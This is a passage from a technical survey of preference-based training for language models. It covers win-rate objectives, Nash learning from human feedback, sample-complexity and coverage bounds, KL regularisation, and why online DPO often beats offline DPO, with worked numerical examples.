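where y comes from the policy, y₀ from the anchor, and h is any strictly increasing function. The proof is short. Every policy is a mixture of policies that always give one response, so the frequency requirement reduces the score to an average over single pairs, and the other requirement fixes what each pair contributes. If h(p) is simply p, the score is the ordinary win rate.

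Reward maximisation is a special case. If h is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, h(p(y,y₀)) equals r(y) − r(y₀), so the score is expected reward minus a constant. When Bradley-Terry holds and there is no KL penalty, the response with the highest reward is optimal for every choice of h and anchor. If Bradley-Terry fails, different choices can lead to different optimal policies, and the theorem doesn't determine which choice to use.

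The frequency requirement is also restrictive, because it makes a policy's score the average of its responses' scores. A policy therefore gets no credit for variety. If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, a policy that always suggests tea gets the top score. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should sometimes suggest coffee has to reject the requirement, and with it the conclusion that only win rate matters.

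### Which methods optimise it

Apart from the KL penalty, RLHF directly optimises a form of win rate. Any improvement in its objective therefore means a better score on that measure or a policy closer to the reference. DPO has the same optimum, but an improvement in its loss doesn't guarantee either, partly because the loss is computed only on responses in the data.

Fresh samples don't fully solve this. In one of Zhang and Ranganath's examples, raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, and the reference policy gives A, B and C 10%, 50% and 40% of the time. At β = 1, a policy that gives them 60%, 7% and 33% of the time has a DPO loss of 0.59. Another that gives them 56%, 43% and 1% of the time has a higher loss, 0.64, yet it wins slightly more often against the reference policy and stays slightly closer to it. The differences are small, but they show why developers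 should choose between versions of a DPO model by measuring win rates rather than comparing losses.

Supervised training on the preferred responses is weaker still. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, perfect imitation of the winners multiplies each response's probability by twice its average win rate. No response can therefore become more than twice as likely. The resulting policy's win rate against the reference is

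1/2 + 2 × (variance of the responses' average win rates).

The three answers about the South African president have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average win rates are 39%, 62% and 80%. Imitating the winners changes the probabilities to 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. The new policy beats the old one only 54% of the time, while always giving the best answer would win 80% of the time.

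In theory, RLHF should do best and imitation worst. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, using a judge model both to label the comparisons and to score the results. RLHF fell well short of what its optimum would achieve, and replacing the learned reward with the judge's exact preferences didn't help. They then tried 36 combinations of h, β and the source of the preference probabilities on each dataset, and no choice was consistently better than the others. The training loss predicted the final win rate much more reliably than these choices did.

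Some of that correlation is built in, because the loss includes a form of win rate. There is stronger evidence of optimisation problems in the HH-RLHF results, where 15 of the 36 runs finished with a win rate below 50%, the score the unchanged model would have got. But these runs all used PPO on one small model, and better tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

### A policy that no rival beats

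When preferences form a cycle, the best policy depends on which anchor policy it is compared against, just as paper is the best choice against rock but loses to scissors. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid choosing an anchor by seeking a policy that is preferred at least half the time against any other policy.

They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates p(y,y'). It can represent cycles, and with unlimited data its estimates don't depend on how often raters compare each pair. It may also be more accurate. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of model from Llama-3-8B on the same data. The preference model ranked 94.8% of reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 87.8% for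 the reward model, but the two were almost equally accurate on chat.

Let P(π,π') be the probability that a response from π beats one from π'. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning. The aim is to find

π* = argmax over π of [min over π' of P(π,π')].

This is a *Nash equilibrium* of the game, meaning that if both players use π*, neither gains by switching.

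Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. If two players choose policies in turn, the second can guarantee winning at least half the time by copying the first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that, with a finite number of responses and policies that can randomize among them, the first player can guarantee as high a win rate as the second. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every rival.

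Suppose the policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities a, b and c. A rival who always plays paper wins with probability a + b/2, counting a tie as half a win. This is at most half only if a ≤ c. The same calculation requires b ≤ a for a rival who always plays scissors and c ≤ b for one who always plays rock, so all three probabilities must be one third. The same holds for the earlier cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time, because weaker preferences shrink every advantage equally.

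Munos and colleagues argue that equilibria reflect diverse preferences better than reward maximisation does. In their example, three groups each care about only one pair of responses, and their preferences together form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. RLHF without a penalty always gives one response, and a small change in the size of the groups makes it switch completely to another. (With a KL penalty, RLHF would change gradually too.)

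This benefit depends on preferences forming a cycle. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the equilibrium always gives that response. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, it gives blue, whether or not green is an option. But when 70% of people prefer tea, it also gives tea every time.

### Adding the penalty and finding the equilibrium

In practice the game includes a KL penalty for each player, so the first player's payoff becomes

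P(π,π') − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · D_KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, so there is exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy must be the best reply to itself. By the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF, this means

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/β),

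where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response from π*. Win rate against the policy itself takes the place of the reward, and it changes as the policy changes.

Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses in the 70% cycle 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives them about 58%, 17% and 25% of the time. Only the third response becomes more frequent, because it usually beats the first, which is the most common. RLHF would leave the reference policy unchanged, since the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward.

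Finding the equilibrium by training is harder than finding the best policy for a fixed reward. A policy that keeps learning to beat its latest version may go from rock to paper to scissors and back. Averaging all the past policies fixes this in theory, but developers would have to store every version of a huge model. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that after T steps

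D_KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for each response.

Later algorithms converge faster. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves linear convergence to the regularised equilibrium, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves linear convergence without a KL penalty, after an initial period, if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, but language does not, because every response would have to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, and a single piece of gibberish that loses to everything would violate that.

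Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network. For simple self-play, they can prove convergence only when the KL penalty is strong enough, and in their experiments a weak penalty led to uneven progress. They add a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. This removes the need for a strong KL penalty, but the proof still requires conditions on the network that are hard to check for a large model.

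Evidence from language models is encouraging but doesn't show that preference cycles are the reason to use these methods. On a summarisation task, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF model about 60% of the time, according to a language-model judge. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because one method used a preference model and the other a reward model. With Gemma-3-4B, Tiapkin and colleagues' method beat online IPO, which seeks the same kind of equilibrium, 56% of the time. It beat an online version of DPO, which isn't designed to solve the game, only 53% of the time. More stable training could explain these gains even if the raters' preferences contained no cycles.

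### Learning the game from limited data

These convergence results assume that the learner either knows the preference probabilities or can request new comparisons throughout training. Ye and colleagues study a learner that must estimate them from n comparisons collected in advance. A policy that looks unbeatable under the estimated preferences may lose under the real ones, so their method keeps every preference function that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among them.

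With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's payoff against its toughest rival falls short of the equilibrium value by at most

4 · √(2 log(N/δ) · C / n),

where N is the number of candidate preference functions and C measures coverage. Four times as much data halves the bound. But C is small only if the data reveal how the equilibrium policy fares against every possible rival, and Ye and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. Even between two related models, the 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, they measured a KL divergence of 456 nats. They therefore also propose collecting comparisons during training, with a second policy that seeks out the match-ups the learner is least sure about.

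*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) improves the rate for a fixed dataset from 1/√n to roughly 1/n by using the KL penalty instead of worst-case reasoning, but it needs the same kind of coverage. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) shows that it is enough to compare the current policy's responses with the reference policy's, so the second policy needn't seek out uncertainty. But its bound multiplies the squared error in the estimated preferences by (2/β)e^(1/β), which is about 440,000 at β = 0.1. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds deliberate exploration to a simpler iterative method and proves a guarantee without an exponential factor.

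### Estimating an ideal language model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that most guarantees for RLHF only show that training approaches the optimum of the RLHF objective, without explaining why anyone should want that optimum. It assumes instead that there is an ideal language model, π*, and that raters choose a over b with probability

π*(a|x)^γ / [π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ],

where γ is positive. If the ideal model gives a three times as often as b, raters choose a 75% of the time at γ = 1 and 63% of the time at γ = 0.5.

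This is still a Bradley-Terry model, with γ log π*(y|x) as the reward, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. But the reward now represents how often an ideal model would give the response, rather than usefulness that training should maximise.

The paper derives three ways to estimate π*. One fits the policy directly to the choices, using DPO's loss without the reference probabilities. Another trains a reward model and then teaches the policy to predict the same preferences. The third maximises

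E[r(x,y)] + γ · H(π) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where H is the entropy of the policy. This is RLHF with an added reward for variety.

For the direct method with β = 0, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̂)] ≤ K · (C/γ²) · log(M/δ) / n,

where π̂ is the learned policy, M is the number of candidate policies, C is again a measure of coverage and K is a constant. The other two methods also have errors that shrink in proportion to 1/n. All three proofs assume that π* is among the candidates and that the rewards lie within a fixed range.

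K can grow exponentially with that range. Nearly all of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token sequences are gibberish. An ideal model must give a typical gibberish sequence a probability below 10^(−470), while a good answer might have a probability of 10^(−30). The range of log-probabilities is then about 1,000, which makes the bound useless for any dataset people could collect.

The account does explain clearly how to avoid collapse onto a single response. In ordinary RLHF, as the coffee and tea example showed, a strong penalty preserves the reference policy's bias and a weak one leads to collapse, and more data doesn't help. With the entropy term, the optimal policy is proportional to

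π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+γ)) · e^(r(x,y)/(β+γ)).

As β approaches zero, the reference policy's influence disappears and the formula becomes e^(r/γ), which is proportional to π*. For the three answers about the president, with γ = 0.5, the probability of the best answer rises from 51% at β = 0.5 to 78% at β = 0.1, and approaches 87% as β approaches zero. Under ordinary RLHF, it rises from 66% to above 99.9% over the same two values of β, and approaches 100%.

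But the comparisons don't determine γ. The same rewards fit an ideal model that gives the best answer 67% of the time at γ = 1, or 87% of the time at γ = 0.5. Developers have to decide how varied the ideal model is, much as they decide β in RLHF. (The target at γ = 1 is the one Xiao and colleagues proposed to prevent preference collapse.)

The entropy term made little difference in experiments. On summarisation with Pythia-6.9B, the policy beat human-written summaries 84% of the time with the term and 82% without it. The direct method did better than DPO on most tests, including a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 53% to DPO's 45%. These results are win rates, but the theory is about closeness to π*, which nobody can measure for a real language model.

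### How the three aims differ

The table compares the accounts on the same raters, assuming no KL penalty and unlimited data. The win-rate column uses an anchor that gives every response equally often.

| Raters' preferences | Highest win rate | Nash equilibrium | Target distribution, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer tea, 30% coffee | Always tea | Always tea | Tea 70%, coffee 30% |
| Five people, three colours | Always red | Always blue | Red 51%, blue 38%, green 11% |
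| Each response beats the next 70% of the time | Any policy | Each a third | Each a third |

Win-rate maximisation requires someone to choose the anchor, and red wins in the example only because the anchor often gives green. The Nash equilibrium needs no anchor, but it has to hold up against every possible rival model, however unrealistic. The target distribution gives some probability to the responses that a minority of raters prefer, but it assumes that we can infer from raters' choices how often an ideal model would give each response.

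### Is beating other responses the same as being good?

One objection is that the best of several bad answers still wins. If most raters wrongly believe that Jacob Zuma is president, the answer naming Zuma has the highest win rate and is the Nash equilibrium. If raters prefer flattery 60% of the time, always flattering is optimal under both accounts.

The objection overstates Zhang and Ranganath's claim, which is that win rate is the only score that matters "based on preference data alone". Additional information, such as fact-checks, evidence of harm or measures of how much people care, can justify a different score. Reward models have the same problem, because a learned reward has meaning only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

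Winning can still imply something about quality if each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry, because the bound from Gölz and colleagues described earlier then limits how far the Nash policy's average utility can fall below the best available. But this bound concerns what raters value, so it doesn't help when raters are mistaken.

A well-chosen anchor can also make a win rate more informative. Beating a weak model may be weak evidence of quality. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained only to beat the supervised model did so 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF model in 85% of comparisons. Beating an answer that an expert has checked is better evidence, provided the raters can recognise what makes that answer good.

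## How many comparisons are needed: sample complexity and generalisation

Developers have to estimate their target from a limited number of comparisons, whether they aim for a high reward, a high win rate or an ideal distribution. A *sample-complexity* theorem gives a number of comparisons that is enough. It usually states that with at least n comparisons, the learned policy's regret is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for bad luck, such as a run of careless votes. *Regret*, which earlier described a single clip or response, here means the reward lost by using a policy instead of the best one allowed, averaged over prompts.

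### Realisability and coverage

Suppose raters compare the answers "Jacob Zuma" and "Cyril Ramaphosa" a million times, and the true rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The reward model learns this gap almost exactly. A third answer names Ramaphosa and adds three paragraphs of invented biography. Its true reward is −1, but no rater has seen it, and the reward model gives it a score of 3, perhaps because the preferred answer in the comparisons was also the longer one. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give the invented biography, with a regret of 2, and another million comparisons of the first two answers wouldn't change that.

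Most theorems exclude such cases with two assumptions. The first, *realisability*, means that the reward model can represent the true reward. The example may well satisfy this assumption, but it fails the second, *coverage*, which requires the data to include the responses that matter. A common measure of coverage is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is the policy being judged and μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. A lower value means better coverage, and the value is infinite for the policy that gives the biography.

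*Uniform* coverage requires the data to cover every policy, while *single-policy* coverage requires them to cover only the optimal one. If the data come from the reference policy that gave the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the uniform value is 10, because some policy always gives the rarest answer. The single-policy value at β = 1 is only 3.4. The difference is far larger with real text. There are roughly 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of 10^(−470) or less, and the uniform value is therefore at least 10^470 for any dataset.

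*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) therefore relies on single-policy coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that this weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for the faster rate that a KL penalty allows, described below.

### Why the best fit can choose badly

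Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. The features are fixed, and usually come from a pretrained model with its last layer removed. If Bradley-Terry holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood fit satisfies

error in the reward gaps ≤ (K/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

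where the error is a root-mean-square average over the compared pairs, K is a constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the gaps that can occur. Four times as much data halves the error. The slope matters because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large gaps, so it takes many votes to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

This bound covers only the pairs that raters compared, in proportion to how often they compared them. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward fails however large the dataset is. Their construction has four responses, and the president example can give its features a meaning:

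| Answer | Names Zuma | Advises checking | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma, with advice | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Zuma | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ramaphosa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramaphosa, with advice | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Raters compare the two Zuma answers n − 1 times, but compare the plain Zuma answer with the plain Ramaphosa answer only once. The rater picks Zuma in that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If the rater does, no other vote contradicts the choice, so the fit gives naming Zuma a large positive weight (about 1.4, given the paper's limit on the size of the weights) instead of its true value of −1. The top-ranked answer then names Zuma, and the regret is at least 1. Expected regret therefore stays near 0.27 or above, although Zhu and colleagues only need to prove that it exceeds 0.1.

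The fit looks excellent by the first bound's measure, root-mean-square error, because with 10,000 comparisons an error of 2.4 on one pair adds only about 0.02.

### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is *pessimism*, the same worst-case reasoning that Ye and colleagues applied to games. The method scores each policy by its lowest reward, relative to a baseline response, under any set of weights that fits the data well. With the plain Ramaphosa answer as the baseline, the Zuma answers score badly because one vote is too little evidence to rule out that they are much worse. The score of the Ramaphosa answer with advice depends only on the weight for giving advice, which the other n − 1 comparisons estimate well. The method therefore avoids the Zuma answers, and its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

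In general, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most the earlier bound times a constant and a term that measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The data needn't cover any other policy. Solving for n shows that on the order of 1/ε² comparisons are enough. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in every problem with the same coverage.

Pessimism needs a baseline because comparisons show only the differences in reward between answers, and the choice of baseline can decide which answer the method picks. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common set of features in the data. In their example, this is the plain Zuma answer, which appears in every comparison. The Ramaphosa answers are the uncertain ones relative to that baseline, so the method would choose the answer that names Zuma and advises checking. The theorem still holds, but its coverage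 term grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the benefit of more data.

When the reward model is a large neural network, nobody can search every set of weights that fits the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. They also show that InstructGPT's shortcut of splitting a ranking of several responses into pairs still recovers the reward, although fitting the whole ranking uses a large dataset more efficiently.

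### How the KL penalty improves the rate

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show that the penalty also reduces the number of comparisons needed, from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε when ε is small. The regret in this result is the shortfall in the full RLHF objective, reward minus penalty. By the earlier derivation of the optimal policy π*, this shortfall is exactly

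β · D_KL(π̂ ‖ π*),

where π̂ is the learned policy.

Suppose the learned policy is optimal for a fitted reward that differs from the true one by a small error Δ(x,y). The error changes the log-probabilities in proportion to Δ/β, and the KL divergence between two similar distributions grows with the square of such changes. The regret is therefore about the variance of Δ divided by 2β. Since the reward error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

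For the three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, overestimating the best answer's reward by 0.1 at β = 1 lowers the penalised objective by only 0.0011. An error a tenth as large lowers it by about a hundredth as much. Without the penalty, the policy gives only the top-ranked response, and a small error can make it switch to a worse one. The loss in reward can then be as large as the error, or twice as large if the fit overrates the worse response and underrates the better one.

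Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Leaving out the term for the number of candidate rewards, some problems require on the order of

min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

comparisons. The penalty therefore helps only when ε is smaller than β. At ε = 0.01, it cuts 10,000 to 1,000 if β is 0.1, but makes no difference if β is 0.01.

The faster rate also applies to an easier target. A strong penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy, so a learner can match the optimal policy with few comparisons without answering much better than the reference policy does.

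### Learning while collecting comparisons

Zhao and colleagues reach the faster rate by collecting comparisons in two batches, the second from a policy trained on the first. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a learner that updates its policy after every comparison. In each round it samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a preference, refits the reward and switches to the optimal policy for that reward. They call this method *greedy* because it uses its current reward estimate directly, whereas earlier methods usually added a bonus for uncertain responses so that the learner would explore them.

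Wu and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds grows as log T, apart from terms for the complexity of the reward class. Older analyses of learning from general preferences gave √T. From a thousand rounds to a million, log T doubles, while √T grows about 32-fold.

Greedy learning can work here because the penalty forces the policy to keep exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any candidate reward gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. The learner therefore never abandons a response because of a few unlucky votes. In simulations with six possible responses, the greedy method's total regret grew at much the same rate as that of methods with bonuses, but was slightly higher. (The next section considers how fresh samples improve coverage.)

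### Finding only the best response

A developer who uses a reward model to pick one response from several needs to know only which response is best. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* measures regret as the reward lost when the top-ranked response is not the best. It assumes that the best response to every prompt has a higher reward than all others by at least a fixed margin. Expected regret then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching an expected regret of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

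Once the error in every reward is less than half the margin, the ranking has the right response at the top and the regret is exactly zero. Regret comes only from the chance of a larger error, and that chance shrinks exponentially. (Large margins also made responses easier to order in Pukdee and colleagues' simulations.)

The margin must hold for every candidate reward, as well as for the true one. This is a strong assumption for language, because a good answer usually has an equally good paraphrase. The paper interprets the margin as separating candidate responses that users could tell apart. This is reasonable when choosing among a few different answers, but less so when searching all possible text.

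The paper tested the prediction by simulating six responses with a true margin of at least 0.27. Over datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 88% of the variation in the logarithm of regret, compared with 66% for a curve proportional to 1/n. The paper presents the simulation only as an illustration. The simulation doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions, because one of its candidate rewards scores every response equally.

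### Comparing the rates

Ignoring every constant, the three rates for a dataset of fixed size give:

| Setting | What counts as regret | Order | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism with a linear reward | Reward lost by the chosen response | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Policy with a KL penalty | Shortfall in reward minus penalty | 1/ε | 100 | 1,000 |
| Best response leads by a fixed margin | Reward lost by the top-ranked response | log(1/ε) | 4.6 | 6.9 |

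Five comparisons are too few to fine-tune a chatbot. The table shows how the number of comparisons needed grows as ε shrinks, but the number at any given ε also depends on the constants.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues prove that a fixed dataset is large enough for greedy learning if

n ≥ (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(M/δ) / ε,

where C measures coverage and M is the number of candidate rewards. Suppose ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05, there are a million candidates and coverage is perfect (C = 1). The bound then requires about 200,000 comparisons at β = 1, 3 million at β = 0.5 and 130 trillion at β = 0.1. A method with the slower 1/ε² rate and a constant of 1,000 would need only 10 million.

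If rewards can be as large as B, the factor e^(2/β) becomes e^(2B/β), so doubling B has the same effect on it as halving β. Zhao and colleagues' bound has a separate factor of e^B, which comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve.

The exponential factor allows for the worst case, in which the best responses are extremely rare under the reference policy. Coverage of the optimal policy can be much better. For the three president answers at β = 0.1, the general limit given earlier allows a response to become 485 million times as likely, but the best answer becomes only 10 times as likely, because it starts at 10% and can't exceed 100%. The huge constant is therefore partly a product of the proof, though a response that starts at one in a billion would still be hard to learn about.

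The logarithmic rate has large constants too. Suppose every candidate reward that ranks the wrong response first has an average loss at least 0.01 higher than the true reward's. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a million candidates, the theorem requires about 180 million comparisons to reach ε = 0.01, and only another 21 million to reach 0.001.

### The bounds at the scale of real models

A million candidates is also far too few for a real reward model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If developers trained only a final layer of 4,096 weights, each stored in 16 bits, log M would be about 45,000, and Wu and colleagues' bound would require roughly 550 million comparisons at β = 1. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, with several comparisons for each.

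The linear bound gives a similar result. With 4,096 features, rewards between −1 and 1, and K set to 1, reducing the error in the gaps to 0.1 takes about 37 million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually vary in far fewer than d directions. If only 50 directions mattered, the requirement would fall to about 450,000. Something like this probably explains why reward models learn from much less data than the bounds require, but the theory doesn't predict how many directions matter.

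Developers also usually train the whole reward network, which makes the reward a nonlinear function of the network's parameters. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows, and they leave open whether it can be removed.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study how well a policy trained on n prompts performs on new prompts from the same distribution. They assume the true reward is available for every response, so n counts prompts rather than comparisons, and there are no noisy preference labels. The reward is again linear in fixed features.

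Their proof uses *algorithmic stability*. If replacing one training prompt hardly changes how well the trained policy does on any prompt, its training score is a good estimate of its score on new prompts. They prove that regret shrinks roughly as 1/√n, provided the training prompts gradually cover the directions in which features vary. The result holds even when the data can't determine the policy's exact weights.

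One term in this bound accounts for chance variation in which prompts the developers sample, and it is informative at a realistic scale. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used for reinforcement learning, this term is about 0.14 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

The term for imperfect training is much less useful. After T steps of stochastic gradient ascent, which uses a sample of the prompts at each step, it is of order T^(−1/8). With ordinary gradient ascent, it is of order T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reducing the term to 0.01 would take 10^16 steps with the stochastic method and 10^8 with the ordinary one.

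Li and colleagues also prove that, with enough prompts, training can recover the true weights exactly, because the rewards contain no noise and the true weights are therefore optimal on every training prompt. But the theorem requires the features to vary in all d directions, where d is the number of features, and the variance in the weakest direction can't exceed 1/d of the largest possible total. With 4,096 features, the theorem therefore requires more than 200 trillion prompts.

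### When no candidate reward is correct

Without realisability, some regret may remain however much data developers collect. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure the problem by ζ, the largest error that the best candidate reward makes on any prompt and response. With rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the total regret over T rounds by a constant times

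(1/β) · [complexity · log(MT/δ) + Tζ²].

The first term grows slowly, but the second grows in proportion to T. The bound on average regret per round therefore levels off at about ζ²/β, ignoring the constant, which is 0.1 if ζ and β are both 0.1. Halving β doubles the bound, since a weaker penalty lets the policy rely more on a wrong reward.

The bound is hard to apply to language models because ζ depends on the single worst error. If every candidate misjudges some piece of gibberish by 0.5, the limit at β = 0.1 is 2.5, which is more than the highest possible reward. The learner also observes noisy scores instead of comparisons, and Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work. Their main algorithm needs to know ζ in advance, although they suggest running versions with different guesses when it is unknown. (A later section considers what happens when optimisation seeks out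 a reward model's errors.)

### Prompts unlike the training prompts

All these theorems assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. If developers train a model on chat questions and customers use it to run commands on a server, none of the bounds applies. The theorems also can't explain why InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages even though almost all its training prompts were in English.

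A good test score can therefore mislead. Suppose developers worry that a model will behave badly in ethical dilemmas, so they train it on dilemmas much like those in their safety test. The theorems give reason to expect a better score on that test, but they do not cover how the model behaves in other kinds of dilemma, which may matter most.

A linear reward model is also accurate on new prompts, even unfamiliar ones, if the comparisons determine every weight accurately and we further assume that the same weights describe what people want on those prompts. But this requires comparisons that cover every direction in which the features of the new prompts vary. Comparisons on chat questions may provide little information about features that matter only when a model runs commands.

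## Why two-stage training on fresh samples often does better

*Online* methods, which train on responses newly sampled from the policy, usually beat *offline* methods such as ordinary DPO, which use a fixed dataset. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source evidence for this and tries to explain it. The result is surprising because a reward model contains no information about raters beyond the comparisons used to fit it, and using it to label new pairs of responses adds none. This follows from the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory that processing data can lose information about their source but can't add any. Fitting a policy directly to the comparisons should therefore do at least as well as going through a reward model.

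### When the reward model changes nothing

The earlier proof that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum assumed an unrestricted policy. Swamy and colleagues prove a version for limited networks, assuming that the reward model can represent the same set of functions as the policy's log-probabilities, log π(y|x). Fitting either the reward model or the policy to the comparisons then selects the same function, log π̂, where π̂ is the directly fitted policy. With β = 1 and an entropy bonus in place of the reference policy, π̂ is also the optimal policy for this reward, so reinforcement learning produces the same policy as direct fitting.

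This holds for any dataset, even a small or unrepresentative one. The version with a reference policy also requires that the network can represent the best unrestricted policies. In the earlier example of a policy with a single dial for caveats, a reward model restricted to the same dial would have made the same mistake as DPO.

### The summarisation experiments

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy, with one extra layer, and learned from the same comparisons. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new comparison. They kept the loss and training settings the same as for offline DPO. Since training used only the ranking,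 the reward variance discussed earlier can't explain any difference between online and offline DPO.

GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
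| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With 600 test posts, the sampling error on one win rate is about two points, so the advantage of roughly six points over a single pass of offline DPO is probably real. Online training also improved a measure that combines the likelihood of the human choices with closeness to the reference policy, so the advantage isn't just a quirk of GPT-4o. But given that result and the gain from a second pass, offline DPO may not have reached its own optimum.

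Swamy and colleagues then test several rival explanations. One is that redundant samples make optimisation easier, as extra clues make a Sudoku easier to solve even when the original clues already determine the answer. When they nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, win rates rose by only about half a point. This is limited evidence against the explanation, since the first batch of redundant samples could have provided most of the benefit.

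The advantage of two-stage training did not depend on reward models making better use of varied data, which was another possible explanation. The researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs written by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o, which made the data much narrower. Offline DPO scored 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO still raised this to 65.2%. Online DPO from the supervised model reached only 58.8% with the same reward model, so the gain seems to depend on where the new samples come from, or on the additional training.

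Reward models might also generalise better than policies do. On held-out comparisons, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model gave the human choices an average likelihood of 0.593, against 0.567 for a policy used as a reward model without a reference policy and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward, where chance is 0.5. The models with higher likelihoods were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues accept this finding but point out that it needs explaining, because all three models started from the same network and used the same data. Training settings may be part of the explanation, since the ordinary reward model used ten times the learning rate and half the batch size.

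### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response well often takes a simpler function than writing a good one. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, and checking that a summary covers a post's main points may be easier than writing it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward model therefore tends to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct fitting has to search through all policies.

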